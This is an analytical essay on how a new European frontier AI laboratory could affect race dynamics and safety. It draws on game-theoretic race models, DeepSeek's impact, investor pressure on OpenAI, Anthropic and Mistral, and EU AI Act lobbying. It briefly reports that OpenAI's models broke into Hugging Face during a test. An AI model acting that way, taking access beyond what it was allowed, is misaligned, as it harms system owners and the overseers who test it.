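*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

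| Outcome | What it is worth to a team |
|---|---|
| The team wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team dislikes a rival's victory. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it must make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is then what it can expect. It holds back as long as

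s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

### A distant entrant and a close one

In the most hostile case, where enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead of its closest rival chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If a new laboratory enters 0.9 behind the leader, nothing changes, because the closest rival is still 0.6 behind. If the new laboratory is only 0.3 behind, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. This happens even if the newcomer does nothing reckless and never wins, because the leader cuts its precautions when the newcomer could overtake it.

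A friendlier newcomer does less harm. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the inequality can also be applied to each rival separately. The leader's safety is then the smallest value of gap divided by enmity among its rivals. A European laboratory 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.5 gives 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, which is the same as the leader's safety before the laboratory entered. Allied governments may well feel this relaxed about an American victory. But a region that built a laboratory because it distrusted American control of AI would have trouble convincing the leaders that it didn't mind losing.

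Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also much closer together than the leaders in this example, within months of each other. In the model, a leader whose rival is level with it takes no precautions. Real laboratories do take precautions, partly because they fear lawsuits, regulators and losing customers, and because coming second would not ruin them. The model therefore overstates how much a close race reduces caution. It still suggests that a newcomer adds the most danger when a clear leader would otherwise have had room to be careful. If three companies already share the lead, a fourth cannot narrow the gap much further.

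### When teams cannot see how capable their rivals are

In the example above, only the closest rival matters. The number of teams matters too when they have to guess. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill counts for more than risk-taking.

If no team knows even its own capability, all n teams choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

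s = µ/(en)

again with a maximum of 1. Doubling the number of teams can halve everyone's safety, even though nobody knows whether the newcomers are any good.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
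|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The last column rises because each extra team might turn out to be close to the leader. An extra team can make the race safer in only one case, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 4, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

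The table suggests that researchers disagree about whether information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are generally safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. States that learn they are far apart compete less, although those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy makes it harder for two firms to slow down, because a firm that hides its newest models can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. If these findings are right, a new laboratory that is well behind would do less harm by letting everyone see how far behind it is.

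### When a laggard catches up

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have fixed capabilities, and many later models leave out late entrants. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, models a race between two equal players, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may join the real race.

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Their knowledge grows by chance, so the state that starts behind may catch up. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both.

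If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds off on deploying its technology. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because it gives the laggard a version worth deploying. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it risks deploying technology it does not yet understand. In that case catching up makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance at less risk. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might.

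Europe, Canada and Japan are closer to Britain's position, at least while they are on tolerable terms with the United States. Their laboratories would add little danger while well behind, and more as they caught up. But a region that started building because the United States had cut off its access would be more hostile from the beginning, which could make it the desperate kind of laggard. Stafford and colleagues also consider whether middle powers should help one great power catch up or pull away, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better than either.

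Limited experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), about 340 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves earned players more but raised their own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

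Contrary to the main prediction, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In an unplanned analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would harm people outside the race.

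### If the newcomer becomes an equal

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between equally capable laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI models to outperforming the best human scientists. In the model, a laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of becoming the commercial leader but bears only part of the extra risk. Adding a competitor strengthens both incentives to speed up, because each laboratory then bears a smaller share of the risk and has one more rival to beat.

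| Laboratories | Share of compute spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. The increases from row to row are more informative, though they also depend on the assumptions. The increases get smaller as more laboratories join, and a fifth laboratory changes nothing because the first four already put every chip they can into capability research. With at least three American companies at or near the frontier, a European one might therefore add much less than the third did.

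This calculation assumes that the number of laboratories does not affect the total risk at a given speed. If each laboratory instead adds its own risk of an accident, the laboratories may race less hard, but the total risk still rises with each new laboratory in every case Gan calculated.

### Open releases, chips and researchers

A new laboratory could also affect the race without coming close to the lead. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an open-weight follower four months behind would put the Americans "on a clock", because criminals and hostile governments could soon download a model as dangerous as the newest American one. American companies would have only a few months to sell each model before a free one matched it, so they might be tempted to test less and release sooner.

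In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American models, so a European open model six months behind would not shorten the time American developers have before an open model catches up. A European model would matter if it beat the Chinese models, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, because the Americans would otherwise have had longer.

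The same reasoning applies to a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines catch-up time as the number of months a leader could stop and still be ahead. That number depends on the nearest rival, so a distant newcomer doesn't change it. But a follower that never threatens the lead can still cause a disaster once its models are capable enough. In the paper's scenario, the follower also learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

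Openness could slow the race if every laboratory practised it. In Gan's model, when all laboratories publish their discoveries immediately, none can get ahead by rushing, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. One European laboratory could not achieve this alone, because its rivals would read its papers and keep their own work secret.

A European open model would put dangerous abilities into more hands if it were better at harmful tasks than anything already available, since users can remove an open model's safeguards. People who want help with an attack will choose the least protected model that is good enough, so careful safeguards on a European model would not stop them from using a Chinese one without them. Keeping the weights private would prevent users from removing the safeguards, but spies would have one more laboratory to steal from, and a new one may be worse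 at security.

A large project would also compete for chips. The 3 million chips in Leicht's plan would equal more than a quarter of the world's AI compute today, though a much smaller share of what will exist in four years. Chip factories take years to build, so at first every chip the project bought would mean one fewer for everyone else. That might slow the leaders slightly. Later, the extra orders would help pay for more factories.

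Hiring could also make the race more or less dangerous. If 150 senior researchers left the leading companies, those companies might progress more slowly for a while, but their methods would spread. If many of the recruits were safety specialists, the most capable models could become less safe.

### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is the best-known case of a newcomer surprising the leaders. The better evidence that OpenAI reacted is a post on X in which Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice and released o3-mini within weeks of R1. It calls the o3-mini release a response to R1, which is doubtful because OpenAI had announced the model in December and planned to release it around the end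 of January.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) covers the eighteen months after R1's release. American companies published more open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Taboga sees this as partly a response to Chinese competition, although Google and Nvidia had published open models before R1. Spending on chips kept growing, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in a year.

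Cheap competition took market share from the four leading American laboratories on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many different models. The share of traffic going to the laboratories' closed models fell from 64% to 23%, but that traffic still grew nearly fortyfold because the whole market grew so quickly.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, American companies again responded with quick product releases, according to Taboga. Moonshot had too few chips to serve everyone and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. Investors mostly sold shares in other Chinese developers. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35% in two days and MiniMax fell 17%, while contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5% and 2%. Other news was moving the markets that week, so these figures do not isolate the effect of Kimi K3. But if investors judged correctly,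 a follower mostly threatens other followers, and a European model as good as Kimi might be a bigger threat to Moonshot than to OpenAI.

This evidence is about prices, release dates and open weights, and does not show that any leading company tested its models less carefully because of DeepSeek. OpenAI even trained o3-mini to check its reasoning against safety policies. However, when OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A careless newcomer could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standards even without taking any of its customers.

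### "Winning" and "catching up" in Europe

European officials and companies have recently described AI as a race. On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave the European Commission a plan that allows Europe 12 to 18 months to build momentum. He had been due to deliver an ordinary report in March but decided AI was moving too fast to wait, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), a Danish news report. The plan would raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030. It also calls for a European chip design company and for European language and industrial models to use in research and cyber security.

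Snabe thinks Europe is far behind in developing AI but can still gain much from using it, and the plan's goal is to lead in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. Euronews' headline, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), presented this as a deadline for catching up. Two days after Snabe's announcement, European companies including Mistral, Airbus and BMW promised to speed up AI development. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) described them as joining forces to "win the AI race".

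These statements are evidence of how people justify spending on AI, not of how a European laboratory would affect OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of the spending would go to industrial uses of AI.

But talk of a race can weaken safety rules even if nobody builds a frontier model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the argument that slowing down for safety checks makes a country vulnerable. Citizens who would normally want protection may then accept weaker rules for national security. A deadline of 12 to 18 months makes this argument easier to use in Europe, where the AI Act took about three years to become law. Snabe also wants simpler rules and faster certification, according to Euronews. That could just mean less paperwork for manufacturers, but people who want weaker safety rules can cite the same deadline.

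A successful European laboratory could give opponents of safety rules in Washington a similar argument. President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and a European model at the frontier might get the same reaction. But it would probably add little to the opponents' case, because they can already point to China.

### The case for another developer

A few companies in two countries could gain enormous power over everyone else, which is one reason to want another developer. An independent laboratory would give people an alternative if those companies, or their governments, abused that power. Race models tend to be used to estimate the risk of disaster and leave out this concern, but the enmity term in Armstrong and colleagues' model can represent some of it.

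Suppose Europe's enmity is 0.5, so it values an American success half as much as its own. If the American leader's safety is 0.6, Europe's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If a European laboratory instead takes the lead by 0.3, and the American runner-up has an enmity of 1, the European laboratory's safety is 0.3. Europe's expected payoff is still 0.3, but the chance of disaster has risen from 40% to 70%. Europe gains if its lead is larger than 0.3, or if it thinks an American victory would be worse than assumed here.

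Having several equally strong laboratories would probably protect people best against domination by any one of them. It is also the most dangerous arrangement in the model when capabilities are public, because no laboratory has a lead it could give up to work more safely. Someone who fears domination more than accidents could reasonably accept that risk.

A new laboratory might also do more safety research than its rivals and publish the results. In Gan's model with three laboratories, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the laboratories did not respond by racing faster. This nine-point drop is larger than the six points that a fourth laboratory adds to the risk. But one newcomer would have to be very good to make the whole field's safety research 25% more productive, and a region could pay for much of the same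 research without joining the race. The main objection to funding research alone comes from Cyron and Jitsev, who argue that people who have never built a frontier model cannot study one properly.

A small safety improvement can also backfire. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it sometimes leads states to deploy a dangerous version of a technology that they would otherwise have avoided. This is more likely when the states are on fairly good terms, because they were cautious to begin with.

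Finally, a public laboratory might be willing to slow down when private ones are not, which would help most if it were in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high enough, a leading firm may pause until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. A follower that holds back puts less pressure on the leader but does not slow it down.

Other laboratories may not slow down when one does, either. Gan finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them. When one of three equal laboratories slows down a little, the others slow down too only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each laboratory would be worth without it. With four laboratories, that threshold rises to eight times. Below the threshold, the others speed up. So adding a well-meaning laboratory can make its rivals less likely to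 slow down when it does.

A region might do more good by agreeing to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A middle power that could credibly build a frontier model might offer not to, in exchange for guaranteed access to American ones. If the United States kept the agreement, the region would get much of what it wanted from its own laboratory without becoming another competitor.

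## Whether investors and competition change a lab founded for sovereignty or values

A lab founded to be more careful or more independent has to stay that way after it starts raising money. OpenAI and Anthropic both began by promising to put humanity's interests first, and Mistral offered Europe an open alternative to American AI. All three have since taken billions from investors, so their histories are the best available evidence of how long a regional lab might keep to its founding purpose.

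### How money could change a laboratory

Investor pressure is the incentive to put growth, revenue and release dates first because funders expect a return. The argument that it would change a new laboratory has four steps:

1. Training frontier models costs more than donors and grants provide, so the laboratory sells shares.
2. Investors buy the shares because they expect fast growth.
3. The laboratory can grow fast only if its products match its rivals'.
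4. It therefore releases models when its rivals do, and lobbies against rules that would slow it down.

Each step could fail. A government could cover all of the laboratory's costs. Some investors may want more than a financial return, as ASML might, since it is both a shareholder in Mistral and a customer. Customers might pay for privacy or control over their data, which would let the laboratory grow with a weaker model. A board with enough power could refuse a release, or a law could delay every company equally, so that none lost customers by waiting.

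Pressure to keep up with rivals can also rush a laboratory that has no investors. Outsiders often cannot tell whether investors or rivals are causing the rush, but the remedies differ, because more patient shareholders would not relieve the pressure from a rival's new model.

### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit and announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors gave only about $130 million. In 2019, it turned to investors, creating a for-profit arm whose first backers could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Any return beyond that would go to the non-profit.

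In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom it accused of not being consistently candid. Nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board left. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but the board could not enforce its decision even though it had the legal right to overrule the company's leaders.

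A year later, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for changes. In a letter to California's attorney general defending its plans, OpenAI (2025) blamed the changes in its structure on "intense competition from for-profit companies who are focused on private gain".

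The two sides settled in October 2025. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The new company had no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and Microsoft held 27%.

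The foundation also kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the critics' group Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general had won. The most important require directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders in safety and security decisions, and allow the foundation to halt a model's release. The group still thought the outcome went against OpenAI's charitable purpose, but was much better than the first plan.

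Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was illusory, because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so in 2023 and failed, which supports his point more than it weakens it. Public officials with legal power over the charity and no shares in the company protected the mission best.

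OpenAI has kept its safety framework, but a 2025 clause lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

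### Anthropic and its trust

A group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) compared its corporate documents up to 2024 and found that its legal purpose, to develop AI responsibly for humanity's good, had changed only slightly in wording.

The founders thought this legal form was too weak because it allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. So they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of shares, which lets it elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Investors also got a board seat. Large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which led early critics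 to say the trust might be powerless.

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the trust the general power to elect and remove most of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds one share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Outside investors will therefore have very little formal power over Anthropic.

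The trust has limits too. The AI writer Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Its membership has also moved away from AI safety. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research group on aligning AI with human intentions. When Anthropic appointed the former central banker Ben Bernanke, it said the four trustees had experience in global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

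Outside shareholders would find it difficult to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, they must hold 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's size, that means shares worth tens of billions of dollars.

Investors with few votes can still put pressure on a company because it has bills to pay. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to spend about $800 billion on compute. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion, but counts only future leases of compute and infrastructure. Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.8 billion a quarter, the larger figure would equal nearly twelve years of revenue. Anthropic can meet these commitments only by growing quickly,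 regardless of who elects its board.

### What Anthropic changed in its safety policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each would require, and it committed Anthropic to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table uses the comparison in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

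| | Earlier policy | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would stop if safeguards fell behind | No such commitment |
| Existing safeguards for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic must have them | The same, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | Anthropic's own future standard | A recommendation for the whole industry |
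| A model that could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risks acceptable | No such duty; the whole industry should make a similar case at a higher level of capability |
| Reports on overall risk | None at regular intervals | Every three to six months |

Anthropic's earlier commitment was weaker than the first row suggests. The original policy let it loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The second version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

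Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It also feared that pausing while others continued would let less careful developers take the lead. Taken at face value, that fear means competition influenced the decision. Anthropic did not mention investors, but falling behind would also have cost it the revenue it needs.

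A lab's mission can become a reason to compete. Anthropic argues that it needs frontier models to do useful safety research, and commercial success to pay for them. A European lab could similarly argue that it cannot protect Europe's independence with a model nobody buys. Its leaders could sincerely believe this and still make the choices a growth-minded investor would want.

### When the laboratories resisted

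Anthropic has given up business for its principles at least once. It refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

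The founders still controlled Anthropic and were a few months away from selling shares to the public, so quarrelling with a government was financially risky. That they did so anyway is strong evidence that investors had not removed every limit. But this limit concerned how customers use a model, and keeping it did not require Anthropic to develop its next model more slowly.

Leaders of both companies have also asked for slower development. Amodei called for it in September and Altman backed the call, and both published plans in November. Investor pressure therefore does not always lead to lobbying against rules. Part of the appeal may be that a limit on everyone protects companies that are already ahead, but Amodei's proposed waits would delay Anthropic's own products as well.

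Neither company has offered to slow down alone. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in whatever others do, but wants the rest of its proposals to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if its models did not learn to improve their successors, which Amodei's law would delay. This is consistent with a chief executive who sincerely wants a legal limit but will keep pace with rivals until there is one. It suggests that binding rules would do more to slow development than a careful founder would.

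Selling shares to the public will make it harder for a lab to keep to its founding values. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the test will come when public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). There are few precedents, because the public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller and sell nothing as dangerous as frontier AI.

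### Mistral's investors

Mistral is the closest example to a new regional lab. Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta started it in April 2023, and it soon became Europe's best-known AI company. It promised open models and European independence, but not more caution than American labs. In 2025 it agreed to supply models to Helsing, a German defence company. Communications of the ACM's *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap* reports that the models would help weapons decide what to strike and when. A region that wanted Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons would not get them just by buying from a European company.

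American funds have backed Mistral since its first funding round, which Lightspeed led in June 2023. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists the American investors Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, Nvidia, and funds managed by BlackRock among the company's current shareholders. ASML led the 2025 round. In September 2026, Samsung led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, so the new shares were at most a seventh of the company.

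A list of shareholders does not show who controls a company, and no American investor could withdraw model weights that Mistral has already published. In its announcement, Mistral also defines sovereignty as a customer's control over its own data, models, computers and finished systems, which does not depend on who owns Mistral. That definition is useful to a bank, but a government worried about foreign influence over the next model would want more. Yew and colleagues warn about this kind of redefinition.

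The new investors also have high expectations. If Mistral's revenue is still below 1% of Anthropic's, as Grimm and a co-author wrote in June, it was earning less than about $700 million a year when investors valued it at some $24 billion, at least 35 times its annual revenue. That price makes sense only if they expect Mistral to grow several times larger. Mistral says it will spend the money on research, more compute and international growth. It may be able to grow without matching the best models, since it sells control as well as capability, and over 125 large companies use it. Such growth would contradict the third step of the argument, which Mistral tests better than any other laboratory.

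### The fight over foundation models in 2023

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add duties to the draft AI Act for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. Mistral, founded two months earlier, and Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that Germany hoped would become its own champion, opposed the idea.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying, used meeting records and documents that its partner organisations had obtained to describe how Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied politicians and officials. Mistral had 22 employees, but its representatives met the head of the European Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding and also dined with President Macron. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, including Chancellor Olaf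 Scholz, and its founder attended the cabinet's summer retreat. The company's lobbying papers insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models, and the German government adopted the same position.

Mistral's chief lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. As a minister in 2022, he said "we need more regulation" even if that made Europe's rules differ from America's. A year later, he helped organise an open letter from 150 companies warning that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. He held shares in Mistral that reportedly earned €23 million, and French senators criticised the conflict of interest. But ChatGPT had come out in between and changed many people's minds about AI, so he may have changed his view for reasons other than money.

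Talks on the AI Act broke down on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy refused tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). The three governments preferred codes of conduct.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, defended this position in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. Mensch compared a model to a programming language such as C. People write malicious software in C, and governments respond by banning that software and protecting networks, not by regulating C. This argument was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it is much weaker for models that, unlike C, can act on their own, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

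The final Act gave the companies only part of what they wanted. It dropped many of Parliament's proposed duties but still regulates models, with heavier duties for those above a threshold of training compute. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold at the time. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder was also satisfied. Mistral's Large 4 is now very likely above the threshold, which would subject the company to some of the rules it opposed.

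It is uncertain how much the two companies influenced the result. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were lobbying for similar changes, and 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with business interests. The governments also had their own reasons. In April 2023, before most of these meetings, officials in Germany's economy ministry had recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI. But a small European company could ask for weaker rules in the name of sovereignty, which Google could not do convincingly.

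In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and began distributing its models. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the Act. Green members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap shows that lawmakers could learn little about Mistral's business plans from its claim to independence. It does not prove that Mistral was a front, and the company had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

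These events are weak evidence of investor pressure in particular. Mistral took its position within months of its founding, so its investors are unlikely to have talked it out of an earlier one. It opposed the rules because it was a small company trying to catch up, as a new regional laboratory would be. Germany had used political influence to support Aleph Alpha, but within a year of the deal the company had given up competing in large general-purpose models and turned to software for companies and governments.

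### When the regulator has a stake

A region that builds a frontier laboratory must also regulate it, and the EU has begun to do both. According to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission owns the Scaleup Europe Fund, which helped lead Mistral's September round. France's public investment bank and the state of Luxembourg also own shares in Mistral. The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act against Mistral. A private firm, EQT, manages the fund, so the officials who could fine Mistral do not manage the investment. But a heavy fine or a recall would still reduce the value of a public asset and embarrass the politicians who promoted it.

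The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency. The EU could likewise move enforcement of its rules on general-purpose AI models out of the European Commission. This would not remove the political pressure, since ministers would still want their champion to succeed.

The EU also depends on private investors to fund its AI plans. In 2025, it announced a €200 billion AI programme, of which the EU AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion. General Catalyst, an American shareholder in Mistral, leads the initiative. That July, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral and ASML, used the initiative to ask for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Mistral's record is mixed, however, because it also promised that month to sign the EU's code of practice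 for general-purpose models.

The companies again got part of what they asked for. In June 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for most high-risk uses by sixteen months. Supporters said it would protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo (2026), a legal critic who thinks the Act regulates too much, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only bought itself time. The law also tightened restrictions on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE, a research project.

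The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as one would expect if the EU's main aim had been to protect Mistral. Its delay to other duties mainly helps companies that use AI in areas such as hiring and credit. Mistral gains indirectly, because some of these companies are its customers. The Omnibus is therefore good evidence that worries about competitiveness can delay safety rules, but it does little to show that the EU delayed them to protect Mistral.

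A better test will be whether the AI Office demands the same risk assessments from Mistral as from OpenAI. If it is more lenient with Mistral, American companies will call any action against them protectionism, and Washington already threatens tariffs over European digital rules. Having a champion could therefore reduce the influence that the EU's market now gives it.

### How far these cases apply to a new laboratory

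All of these companies raised money from investors, so nobody can compare them with similar laboratories that refused it. A laboratory that relied on donations and kept its original purpose would probably be too small to attract attention. The cases support the first step of the argument, because none of these laboratories reached or approached the frontier on donations. But they are not enough to determine how much of the later change came from investors, from rivals or from founders who changed their minds.

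Mistral and Anthropic also show that a region has to say which purpose it wants to protect. Mistral has kept its promises on location and openness, since it still has its headquarters in France and still publishes its best model's weights. Its lobbying disappointed people who assumed a European company would favour strict rules. Anthropic did promise caution, and it kept its existing safeguards but dropped the commitment that could have put it at the greatest disadvantage to its rivals.

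Promises that an outsider could enforce have so far lasted better than those a laboratory could change on its own. State officials forced OpenAI to leave its non-profit in charge, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its own pause commitment. Two cases give only some reason to prefer enforceable promises, and a government that owned the laboratory might be reluctant to enforce them.

A sponsor could also budget in advance for holding back a release. Sharma advises boards to decide who can stop a release, set penalties for going around them, and work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. At the average rate of spending in Leicht's $500 billion plan, 90 days would cost about $31 billion. Much of that would buy chips the laboratory could still use afterwards, so the loss would be smaller. But a finance ministry that had not budgeted for a delay would face the same choice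 as a private investor, while voters waited for the model they had paid for.

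## Whether a public or non-profit lab would escape these pressures

Supporters of a public laboratory expect it to behave much better than OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which all took money from investors. Reddel and Pataki write in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a European public laboratory would serve society instead of shareholders, "thereby avoiding many of the dangerous competitive dynamics" of the leading companies.

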